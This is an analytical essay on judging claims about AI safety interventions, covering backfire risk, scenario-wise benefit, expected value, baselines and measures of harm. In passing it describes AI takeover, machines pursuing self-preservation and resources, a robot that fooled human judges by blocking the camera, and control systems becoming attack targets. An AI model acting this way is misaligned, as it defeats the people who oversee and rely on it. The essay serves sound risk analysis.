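# Small downside, positive in every scenario, or a good bet: judging claims about AI safety interventions

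## Three different claims made for AI safety work

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. People in the field do technical research, advise governments, campaign, give money and found organisations. An *intervention* is any deliberate attempt of this kind to make the arrival of advanced AI go better. People defend interventions by claiming that they can do little harm, that they help in every scenario, or that their expected value is high. In conversation, people treat these three claims as interchangeable, but any one of them can be true of an intervention when the other two are false.

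### The danger, and the danger in the remedies

The *capabilities* of an AI system are the things it can do, such as writing software or carrying out a long task without help. *Alignment* is the problem of building a system that pursues the goals people intended. AI safety is broader and includes anything that lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) treats alignment as central to AI safety. A *frontier AI company* trains the most capable models of its day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the field in late 2026, and all three employ some people to advance capabilities and others to work on alignment.

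In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares humans facing a far more intelligent machine to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He argues that humans would fare badly by default in that position, drawing on two theses that Brundage summarises in a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so greater intelligence does not bring better goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves and gathering resources. Brundage repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep humans "safe and happy" might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

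People still disagree about how likely any of this is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) collects some older estimates. Experts in one survey gave, on average, an 18 percent chance that machines able to do most human jobs would cause an existential catastrophe. The median expert in another gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about 10 percent this century. Others doubted the premise. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, saw no plausible way for one project to improve its system vastly faster than the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has since become a prominent advocate of caution, thought in 2015 that growing complexity might stall AI research. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but people who work on the problem still don't agree on the probability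 of a scenario such as "alignment is hard".

Safety work can also *backfire*, meaning that it leaves things worse than the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without it. A method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful and so speed up development of the next one, which is called *capabilities spillover*. Bostrom warned that safety work that "burns down the AI fuse" could easily do net harm. *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) adds that AI companies that feel safer may become complacent and take less care. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, a forum post, includes bad regulation, campaigns that turn people against the cause, and the part that AI safety activity played in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

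*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, gives the bleakest version of the worry. It builds on the case of a climber who is doomed to fall, where anyone who helps the climber go higher makes the fall worse. Safety measures that prevent small failures might likewise let AI grow more powerful before the failure that nobody prevents. The damage from any particular fall is uncertain, because there may be pillows on the ground as well as spikes, and a more powerful AI may help people build better protections. The argument requires only that the *expected* damage, averaged over spikes and pillows, rises with the height. But it leaves out that help may also make the climber less likely to fall at all. Help then does harm only if the added damage from a fall outweighs the reduced chance of one, and the analogy cannot settle whether it does.

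### The claims in plain words

Suppose a traveller has ordered a taxi to the airport and is deciding whether to leave an hour earlier than planned. The planned departure is the baseline. A *scenario* is one of a stated list of ways the world might be, and the two scenarios here are a clear road and a jammed road.

*Low backfire risk* is the claim that the harm an intervention may do is small. This looks right for the early departure. If the road is clear, the traveller wastes an hour in the departure lounge, and it is hard to think of a much worse outcome. To support the claim, she has to say how likely and how large each harm is, because "little harm" can describe a rare disaster or a certain nuisance, and few people would treat those alike. She must also say whether she is measuring harm in hours, money or sleep. Low backfire risk doesn't show that leaving early does any good.

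*Positive sign across scenarios* is the claim that the average effect is better than the baseline in every scenario on the list. Leaving early doesn't meet this standard, because on a clear road the traveller would have done better to stay at home for another hour. Taking the train might meet it. If the train is much faster than the taxi when the road is jammed and, on average, ten minutes faster when the road is clear, the traveller can choose it without knowing how likely a jam is. This is the claim's great appeal. But the average can be positive in both scenarios even if one train in two hundred breaks down between stations and a few passengers miss their flights. The claim also doesn't specify how large the gain is, and it covers only the listed scenarios, which in this example don't include a rail strike.

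*High expected value* is the claim that gains and losses, weighted by probability across all scenarios, add up to a large positive number. Suppose that leaving early is worth twenty hours to the traveller if the road is jammed, because it saves the flight, and wastes one hour if the road is clear. If the road jams one day in ten, the average gain is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 hours, so the claim can hold even though leaving early makes things slightly worse nine days out of ten. If the road jams one day in fifty, the average is 0.02 × 20 − 0.98 × 1, a loss of a little over half an hour. The two sums differ only in the probability of a jam, so anyone who claims high expected value has to defend the probabilities.

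The claims are linked in one way. If an intervention is net positive in every scenario, and the list of scenarios is complete, its expected value is above zero whatever the probabilities, though not necessarily high.

### "Robust" as a name for all of them

Some writers distinguish such standards. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) says that a good intervention on the risks of conscious AI should not make other bad outcomes much more likely or more severe. It treats three other considerations as separate from this one: ranking options by their worst outcome, maximising expected value, and relying as little as possible on uncertain information. More often, writers call an intervention "robust" without saying which claim they mean.

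Later writers borrowed from Bostrom's advice in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom worries that even well-meant interventions may prove counterproductive. To limit the risk of doing harm, he advises people to prefer problems that seem "robustly positive-value", meaning that the solution "would make a positive contribution across a wide range of scenarios", and to use means that are acceptable from a wide range of moral views. He also wants the problems to be elastic, so that a little extra effort produces much more progress. Bostrom thinks that encouraging kindness has robustly positive value but, without some breakthrough idea, low elasticity.

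So fear of backfire motivates the advice, the test is whether a solution would be positive across scenarios, and elasticity covers part of what an estimate of expected value needs, namely how much an extra unit of effort achieves. Passing the test doesn't rule out backfire, because a team can do damage while working toward a solution that would be excellent to have. DiGiovanni distinguishes *outcome robustness*, meaning that the intended change would be good, from *implementation robustness*, meaning that the action would bring it about without side effects that outweigh it. Bostrom seems to have been aware of this gap. He thinks strategic analysis and building a well-informed base of supporters and donors best meet his requirements. Technical safety research comes later in the chapter, as a more specific objective, along with the remark about the fuse.

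An early objection to the advice appeared in the comments on *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group page about the chapter. One participant wrote that preferring robust projects to those with the best expected results sounded like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds that is usually undesirable. The participant said the preference could make sense if people habitually overrate the benefits of their own projects and underrate the harms, but noted that Bostrom had not argued this.

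McAleese, who takes the idea from Bostrom, defines a robustly positive action as one that is "very likely to be beneficial across a wide range of possible scenarios". Within a page or so, McAleese makes a different claim, that AI safety research qualifies because it lowers existential risk and "is unlikely to backfire". The definition requires checking each scenario, but this defence offers a general reduction in risk and a low chance of backfiring. Safety research may well help in every scenario, but a low chance of backfiring can't show that, because research that changed nothing would also be unlikely to backfire.

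Other sources use "robust" differently. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* uses it for choosing assumptions to minimise the risk of dangerous mistakes, even though this may mean missing out on much possible good. That is close to low backfire risk. DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument for its being net-positive does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, which is a condition on a claim about overall value. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) said that faster growth of the effective altruism movement looked "robustly good". He later called a method for handling moral doubt robust, meaning that it was "unlikely to have a totally crazy implication".

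In remarks quoted in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said that people will always tend to overestimate how "robustly good" their actions are, and he put the odds of doing net good at worse than 51 to 49. He also called AI safety a great cause and thought the work high impact. These views are consistent because expected value depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as on their odds, so a near coin-toss can be a good bet if the possible gain is large enough. His view that the work is high impact therefore doesn't imply that he thought it unlikely to do harm.

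### No-regret and low-regret measures

People who plan for climate change ran into a similar problem and made separate terms for it. The UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), which the British government set up in 1997 to help organisations prepare, defined two of them in its guidance note *Identifying adaptation options* (2007). A *no-regrets* measure is worthwhile however much the climate changes. One of the note's examples is mending leaks in the water network, which saves water in today's climate and would save scarcer water in a drier one. A *low-regrets* measure has relatively low costs and may have relatively large benefits, mostly if the projected changes arrive. An example is giving a new building extra capacity for ventilation and drainage, where most of the extra money would be wasted if the climate stayed the same.

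A no-regrets measure is positive in every scenario, where the scenarios are different amounts of climate change. A low-regrets measure has a small downside and a possible large gain. Neither definition depends on how probable the scenarios are, so neither implies high expected value.

Not all planners kept the distinction between no-regret and low-regret actions. In *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*, a 2012 brief on options for Scotland, Martin found that the City of London Corporation distinguished the two terms much as UKCIP did, while the UK's Adaptation Sub-Committee gave them a single definition. CS-NOW, a UK climate research project, uses "no/low regret" as one term for actions with little or no trade-off.

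The distinction is useful in AI safety too, but the word "cost" needs care. An owner who never uses the extra headroom mainly regrets the money, and the budget limits that loss. An AI intervention can do harm through how other people respond to it, and a small budget does not limit that harm. In his talk, Bostrom gave the example of a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list, which costs almost nothing and saves everyone a little time. If the main effect is to help AI along, he said, the secretary may have made the world worse in expectation. The example is half a joke, but it shows that being cheap does not make an action unlikely to do harm.

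### What turns on the difference

Low backfire risk alone does little to help a funder compare grants, because a grant that achieves nothing can be as safe as one that achieves a great deal. To compare them, the funder has to estimate each grant's expected value, which requires probabilities the funder is prepared to defend.

A researcher deciding whether to publish a new technique has to work out who would use it, and for what. Even if alignment research is well worth funding on average, this particular paper could still give a frontier company a faster way to train its next model.

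A critic has to know which claim is being made, since a fact that refutes one may not refute another. One plausible scenario in which an intervention does more harm than good on average refutes the claim that it helps in every scenario. That scenario refutes a claim of high expected value only if the critic can also show that it is probable enough, or its harm large enough, that the expected value is no longer high.

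## Fixing the baseline, the measure of value and the scenarios

Two funders can agree about everything a safety project did and still disagree about whether it backfired. One may be comparing the result with what would have happened without the project, and the other with what the same money could have done elsewhere. They may also care about different outcomes or have different scenarios in mind. An evaluator has to fix the baseline, the measure of value and the scenarios before testing any of the three claims.

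### The baseline

Government economists have long had to decide what to compare a policy with. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) tells its analysts to start from their best assessment of the world without the proposed rule, which it calls a "no action" baseline. The world still changes under this baseline. If an AI safety group closes down, for example, companies go on training models and other researchers go on publishing. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises agencies to include the likely responses to other recent rules in the baseline. Where the baseline is uncertain, it suggests comparing every option with each of several baselines.

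The main alternative is to compare an intervention with the next best use of the same people and money. *Counterfactual Impact* (Probably Good, 2023) distinguishes counterfactual impact, which is the difference an action makes compared with not taking it, from opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative. Suppose a grant leaves the world 3 units better than no action would, and the funder's best alternative grant would have left it 5 units better. The grant's effect is +3 compared with no action and −2 compared with the alternative. Both figures are correct, but it would be misleading to say the grant backfired, since it did no harm. So claims about harm, or about whether an effect is positive or negative, make most sense when the comparison is with no action. A funder can then account for opportunity cost by measuring every option from that same baseline and comparing the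 results.

The no-action baseline for a research grant includes what the researcher would do without it. If she would otherwise join a frontier company and speed up its next model, that speed-up is part of the baseline. The baseline leaves out the funder's other possible grants, because the funder can still choose among them.

AI companies face a similar choice when they assess their own models, because they often estimate *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models of 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Under a rule based on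 that comparison, a company may weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

Williams and colleagues doubt that this would leave the total risk unchanged. The risk of misuse would stay the same only if people who want help with a weapon know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people exposed to it, so a second careless company adds to the damage done by the first.

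A baseline that moves with the market can also hide growth in total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers compare each new model with the most dangerous ones already available, every model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, avoids this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that fixed standards are clear and consistent but could handicap development, depending on what others do.

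Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline. The company dropped a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It reasoned that the total risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But for novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy assesses what a team could do with the model that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and suggests comparing this with a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

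A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gave an example of how much can depend on the baseline. Three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10 percent chance of having aligned it well enough. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89 percent. With two developers it is about 86 percent. Each of the three can therefore correctly say that it adds less than three percentage points, although together they create the whole risk. The baseline here is that the other two would carry on if one developer stayed out. If its staying out would persuade another to stop, that baseline is wrong. The commenter accepted that the calculation ignores this kind of coordination.

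### "Someone else would have done it anyway"

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), imagines a doctor who saves ten lives a week for a charity in the developing world. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. MacAskill reasons about harm in the same way. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes climate change worse only if more carbon dioxide reaches the air than would have if the company had hired someone else.

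The replaceability argument is sound within its limits, but people misuse it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes how people ignore the harm or the good a job would do because someone else would do it anyway. The argument shows only that the job's true effect is smaller than it looks, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. The employer may also fail to find anyone else, and a replacement who takes the job leaves another post empty. 80,000 Hours apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs.

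If a share *r* of a project's benefit *G* and harm *H* would have happened anyway, both should be discounted, and the project's own effect is (1 − *r*)(*G* − *H*). As long as *r* is below one, the discount can shrink the effect but cannot change its sign. For example, if a project has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 12, and three quarters of each would have happened anyway, its effect is 0.25 × (10 − 12), or −0.5. Defenders of AI safety work may be tempted to discount only the harm, which would give 10 − 3, or +7, and make this slightly harmful project look clearly beneficial.

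The two shares may differ. Companies might have made a model more useful without help from safety researchers while neglecting an obscure technique for detecting deception. The harm would then deserve a larger discount than the benefit, but anyone who claims this needs evidence for each share. Such evidence is hard to get. People still dispute, for example, who would have developed training from human feedback if safety researchers had not. Even if others would have done the same work two years later, the project brought both its benefit and its harm forward by two years.

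*Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* criticizes people for discounting rival work for a reason that also applies to their own. Some people think little of research on *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale, because aligned AI systems could do it later. But OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to hand over much of alignment research to AI systems. The post argues that anyone who discounts s-risk research for this reason should discount alignment research too. It accepts that alignment research may still make more of a difference, but argues that people overstate the gap.

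### What counts as better or worse

An intervention that lowers the chance of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, looks good if that is the only risk counted. It may look bad to someone who also worries about a person or small group using AI to seize power. *Quotes*, a forum post that collects remarks from interviews in late 2025, explains why the two goals conflict. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner said that a small number of AI companies could coordinate more easily and would be easier for governments to regulate. But this would also leave a very powerful technology in very few hands, which she thinks has historically gone badly.

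Suppose a law puts all advanced AI development under one authority, which lowers the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point and raises the chance of a permanent human dictatorship by two. If AI takeover is a loss of 100 units and dictatorship counts for nothing, the law is worth +1. If dictatorship is a loss of 30, the law is worth 1 − 0.6, or +0.4, and if it is a loss of 80, the law is worth 1 − 1.6, or −0.6. The law does more harm than good once dictatorship is more than half as bad as AI takeover. These figures assume the law can lower the risk of AI takeover by a full percentage point. The interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out that some well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at one in a thousand, and if they are right, the risk is too small for the law to reduce it by that much.

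Dictatorship might even be worse than AI takeover. Tom Davidson leans towards that view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He argues that training rewards AI systems for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty. He adds that the kind of person who seizes power may be vengeful or sadistic. But he admits that if an AI seized power, its training must have at least partly failed. He also expects future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward success more than kindness. His comparison therefore depends on how training methods change, and it is a poor basis for treating either kind of takeover as harmless.

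Another choice is whether to count harm to the AI systems themselves. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain, built from scans of thousands of volunteers. Her makers confine her, watch her and alter her goals to make her safe. If Emma has moral interests, these ordinary safety techniques may wrong her, and the paper argues that the same could happen with advanced successors of today's models. It concludes that, until the ethical problems are resolved, there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, but it does not claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely. *AI Welfare Risks* describes a similar, partial tension between safety and welfare, because reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm systems that have welfare.

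Counting AI welfare doesn't automatically make safety work look worse. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems. Someone who cares about AI systems may therefore still want to prevent takeover, while objecting to particular methods.

No measure of value is neutral. Leaving human tyranny or AI welfare out of the calculation gives it a weight of zero, which few people would defend. Anyone who claims that an intervention is positive should say what they counted. If they aren't sure what should count, they can repeat the calculation with different weights and see whether the result stays positive.

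### The list of scenarios

Whoever lists the scenarios often wants the intervention to pass. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic planned for optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are enough to align AI, intermediate ones, where a lot of work remains, and pessimistic ones, where alignment is impossible. This is a sensible way to plan alignment research, since the scenarios differ in how hard alignment is. It is less suitable for judging a company's own effect on the world, which also depends on how rivals respond and who ends up controlling the technology. A project could be positive on average at every level of difficulty and still do harm whenever rivals respond by racing.

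Whether an intervention is positive in every scenario also depends on how finely the scenarios are divided. The traveller's train was better on average in both scenarios, despite rare breakdowns. If she lists "the train breaks down" as a separate scenario, the train is no longer better in every scenario. If each scenario contained only one outcome, the claim would mean that nothing could go wrong. If a single scenario covered everything, it would mean only that the expected value was above zero. People who disagree about whether an intervention is positive in every scenario may therefore disagree only about how to divide the scenarios.

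A scenario should describe something that the intervention doesn't itself change, such as how hard alignment is. "Companies stop taking precautions" is a poor scenario for judging a safety technique that might cause them to stop, because the harm would be counted as bad luck. It also makes sense to split a scenario if there is a known reason for the intervention's effect to change sign within it. The researcher Wei Dai, whom *Quotes* also cites, distinguishes safety problems that company leaders and policymakers can recognise from those they are likely to miss. Solving the recognisable ones may bring forward the release of a system that still has the others. That is a reason to split "alignment is hard" according to whether leaders can recognise the problems that remain, since the intervention could do harm in one half even if its average effect over both is positive.

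### An invented example

One set of invented numbers illustrates all three tests. It covers three interventions, A, B and C, in two equally likely scenarios, one where alignment is easy and one where it is hard. The effects are in arbitrary units and include everything that matters to the person judging the interventions. The percentages give the chance of each outcome within a scenario.

| Intervention | Outcomes if alignment is easy | Average if easy | Outcomes if alignment is hard | Average if hard |
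|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 (90%) or −1 (10%) | +0.8 | +0.5 (40%) or −1 (60%) | −0.4 |
| B | +20 (70%) or −30 (30%) | +5 | +30 (60%) or −40 (40%) | +2 |
| C | +100 (60%) or −20 (40%) | +52 | +10 (20%) or −40 (80%) | −30 |

B's average in the easy scenario, for instance, is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, or +5.

Zero is what would happen in the same scenario with no action, so the zero for "hard" may be a much worse world than the zero for "easy". B's +2 means that B improves the outcome on average if alignment is hard, though a catastrophe may still be likely. The letters don't refer to real projects.

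## Testing whether the downside is small

Two funders who agree on the facts about A may still disagree about whether its downside is small. One may call it small because A never does more than one unit of harm, while the other calls it large because A does harm more than a third of the time.

### Four measures of harm

Let X be an intervention's effect compared with the baseline, so X is negative when the intervention backfires. "Low backfire risk" can mean that any of four quantities is small. The *probability of harm* is the chance that X is negative. The *expected loss* is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, ignoring gains. The *worst case* is the lowest value X can take. The *tail average* is the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes.

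Since the two scenarios are equally likely, A does harm with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 35 percent. B's probability of harm is the same, at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4. But A's harms are all of size 1, so its expected loss is 0.35, while B's is 0.15 × 30 + 0.2 × 40, or 12.5. C does harm 60 percent of the time, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 40, or 20.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
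|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | P(X < 0) | 35% | 35% | 60% |
| Expected loss | sum of probability × loss over all harmful outcomes | 0.35 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Worst case | lowest possible X | −1 | −40 | −40 |
| Tail average (worst 5%) | sum of probability × loss over the worst 5% of outcomes, divided by 0.05 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

A and B look equally safe if we compare only the probability of harm, but B's expected loss is about 36 times as large. Comparing only the worst cases would miss the difference between B and C.

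*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a forum post, argues that people who compare projects by scale, neglectedness and solvability should also consider how much damage each could do. The discussion there includes placeholder figures from a calculator made by the research group Rethink Priorities. In these figures, a very large project on misaligned AI has a 97.3 percent chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 30 percent chance that the effect is bad. The probability of harm is then 0.027 × 0.3, or about 0.8 percent, which is low but not reassuring, because the probability of benefit is only 1.9 percent.

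The worst case is a poor guide in AI safety because one can imagine almost any action leading to extinction. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from October 2025, Karnofsky said he had heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed one particular person. He added that in his head he finishes the story with "that might be the reason we all go extinct". *AI Safety* points out that the damage may have no maximum, since an AI could do worse things to people than kill them. If every project has the same worst case, comparing worst cases can't help anyone choose between them.

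Banks have a related problem with *value at risk*, the loss that they expect not to exceed with, say, 95 percent probability. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) reports the criticism that this figure does not reflect the size of losses beyond it. Acerbi and Tasche, in *Expected Shortfall*, propose using the tail average instead, which at the 95 percent level is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. Take a project with a 4 percent chance of losing 10 units, a 1 percent chance of losing 100 and no other possible loss. Its value at risk at the 95 percent level is zero. Its tail average is (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100) ÷ 0.05, or 28. If the rarer loss were 1,000, the value at risk would still be zero, but the tail average would rise to 208.

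For most decisions about AI safety, an evaluator should ask for both the expected loss and the tail average. Expected loss does not distinguish a certain loss of 1 from a 1 percent chance of losing 100, and the tail average can miss a small harm that happens nearly every time.

### Listing the channels of harm

To estimate any of these figures, an evaluator needs a list of ways the intervention could do harm. Elias Schmied, who knew of no good list for AI safety as a whole, published *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* in June 2026. Its eight entries are the ones Schmied thought were worth taking seriously.

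| Channel on Schmied's list | What an estimate has to cover |
|---|---|
| Policy work leads to bad regulation, conflict between great powers, polarised politics, or power that is too concentrated or too widely spread | Which of these the policy affects, in which direction and how far |
| Activists turn people against the cause | Whom the campaign wins, whom it loses and how much influence they have |
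| Preventing AI takeover makes human takeover more likely | How bad each kind of takeover would be |
| Attempts at control make AI systems hostile | Whether the method could affect how later systems regard people |
| AI systems have moral interests, and control harms them | Whether they have such interests, and how many systems the method affects |
| Misleading or weak work creates a false sense of security | Which precautions people would drop |
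| The field grows, professionalises and loses some of its integrity | How the project chooses and rewards its staff |
| Safety work speeds up AI progress | How much sooner dangerous systems would arrive |

Schmied left out several other channels as unlikely to matter much. One is that the public may stop listening if predictions of doom fail to come true. That may be a minor concern for the field as a whole, but it would be a major one for an organisation that mainly produces such predictions, so an evaluator should also check the omitted channels against the particular project.

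"A false sense of security" is still too vague to estimate. The evaluator has to say who would come to believe what, and what they would then do. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes several ways this could happen. People may think a technique has worked when it has not. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and the human judges thought it had succeeded. A technique may also work on today's systems but fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft could have used existing methods to make its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned, and that the world may be better off because it didn't. The chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the problem.

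Decision-makers often have little evidence to correct a mistaken impression. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and evidence on how well they work across real-world uses is limited. An evaluator can still estimate the harm from a mistaken impression by breaking it into steps. Suppose a new test for deception has a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If it is misleading, there is a 25 percent chance that a company will trust it and drop another safeguard, causing a loss of 40 units. This adds 0.2 × 0.25 × 40, or 2 units, to the expected loss. All three inputs are guesses, but listing them separately lets a critic identify which ones are wrong.

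Research can also do harm even when everyone judges the risk correctly. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for release to benefit society. As an invented example, suppose the developer would gain 10 units from release and society would gain 20, but in a catastrophe the developer would lose 50 and society 1,000. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent, but society gains only if it is below 2 percent. Research that cuts the chance from 30 percent to 10 percent makes the system safer, but it also leads the developer to release it, and society loses an average of 0.1 × 1,000 − 20, or 80 units. If the research had cut the chance to 1 percent, society would have gained 10 units on average. A regulator could prevent the loss if it had the power to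 block the release, so the estimated downside depends on the law as well as on the research.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gave another example in his interview. An alignment technique might excite people so much that they use it in place of another approach. If the new technique fails and the other would have worked, the project has prevented all the good the other approach would have done. This harm can be as large as the benefit the project's developers hoped for. *Counterproductive Altruism* (2020) makes a similar but more general argument. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, often argue that the best projects do vastly more good than average ones. The paper argues that the same reasons suggest some projects do vastly more harm.

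Successful alignment can do harm too, by changing who holds power. In an interview with Karnofsky, Wiblin suggested that a group might use alignment work to direct an AI more reliably and then seize power, and Karnofsky agreed. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the *principal* is whoever the system is aligned with. The size of this harm depends on who would get the alignment technique and whether they could have controlled their systems without it.

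### Channels that share a cause

Estimating each channel separately can miss a connection between them. False security and the displacement of a better approach can both happen because people overrate a technique. This connection doesn't change the expected loss. Suppose false security has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 20 units, and displacement has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 30. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 30, or 5 units, whether or not the two are connected.

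The other measures do change. If the two harms are independent, there is a 19 percent chance of at least one and only a 1 percent chance of both. The worst 5 percent of outcomes are then a 1 percent chance of losing 50 and a 4 percent chance of losing 30, for a tail average of 34. If both harms happen exactly when people overrate the technique, the probability of harm falls to 10 percent but the tail average rises to 50. An evaluator who misses the shared cause will overestimate the probability of harm and underestimate how severe the harm would be.

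The expected loss can also rise if the harms make each other worse. For example, a company that has dropped a safeguard may do more damage with a more capable model. A technique that makes AI systems more obedient could cause several harms at once, because obedience is useful both to a company in a hurry and to a dictator.

The sum over channels may overstate the expected loss, because a project that does 5 units of damage and 20 units of good in the same outcome has not backfired. After listing the channels, the evaluator should combine the damage with the benefits to get the net value of each outcome, as in the table for A, B and C, and count only the outcomes below zero.

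### From one project to a thousand

A loss of one unit may not matter for a single grant, but a large funder may make a thousand such grants, or a thousand people may follow the same career advice. If the effects are additive, 1,000 copies of A together lose an average of 400 units in the hard scenario (0.4 each) and gain an average of 800 in the easy one. Backing many copies does not protect the funder against the hard scenario, because alignment will be hard for all of them or for none.

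How often the copies do harm, and how much, depends on what else they share:

| What the 1,000 copies share | Probability of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as if alignment could be hard for one copy and easy for the next | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| The scenario, but each copy succeeds or fails separately | about 50% | about 200 |
| The scenario, and all copies succeed or fail together | 35% | 350 |

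The top row shows the diversification that investors hope for, which is impossible here. In the middle row, luck evens out among the copies, so the total is nearly always close to −400 if alignment is hard and close to +800 if it is easy. In the bottom row, there is a 35 percent chance of losing 1,000 units, perhaps because every copy relies on the same flawed test.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar point about safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, so nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and found that the cheap ones shared almost all of the weaknesses they considered. These included training on human feedback,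 training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one, all of which build on the same standard way of training models. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, but it gives funders good reason not to assume that ten grants for different techniques carry independent risks.

Karnofsky is more optimistic about scale. Wiblin asked whether doubling all the work on AI risk could be only 51 percent likely to help. Karnofsky replied that doing far more of everything would probably have better odds, because noise falls as a sample grows. He imagined many people who each have a slightly better than even chance of helping and whose errors are partly uncorrelated. This is a good argument about mistakes that vary from project to project, such as a badly designed experiment or an argument with the wrong official, but it doesn't apply to a mistake that the whole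 field shares. For example, if better control of AI mainly strengthened dictators, doubling the work on control would add to the harm.

Someone who claims that "the downside is small" needs to specify what they are assessing, as well as how they measure the downside. The claim may be true of one researcher's project but false of a programme that funds a thousand like it.

### When a search finds no harm

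People often defend a project by saying that they thought about how it could backfire and found nothing serious. This is stronger evidence the more likely they were to find a serious harm if one existed. Suppose a project has a 40 percent chance of a serious hidden harm. If the harm exists, a short discussion has a 20 percent chance of revealing it, and a long review has a 90 percent chance. Neither produces false alarms. If the short discussion reveals nothing, the chance of a hidden harm only falls to 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6), or about 35 percent. If the long review reveals nothing, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

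Nobody knows these detection rates exactly, but two reviewers who work separately can estimate them roughly. If each finds six channels of harm and three appear on both lists, then each has found half of the channels on the other's list. This suggests that each finds about half of the total, which would then be about twelve, and that together they have found nine. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Here it probably underestimates the total, because both reviewers will tend to find the obvious harms and miss the subtle ones.

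The comments on *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* suggest that even a careful list has gaps. One reader pointed out that security software often has high privileges on the computers it protects, so attackers who break into it can do great damage. Systems built to monitor and control AI could have the same weakness, which was not among Schmied's eight channels. Schmied thought the list was probably incomplete, though people had known about all eight channels for several years. Undiscovered harms are an even larger problem for claims about expected value, because gains can go undiscovered too.

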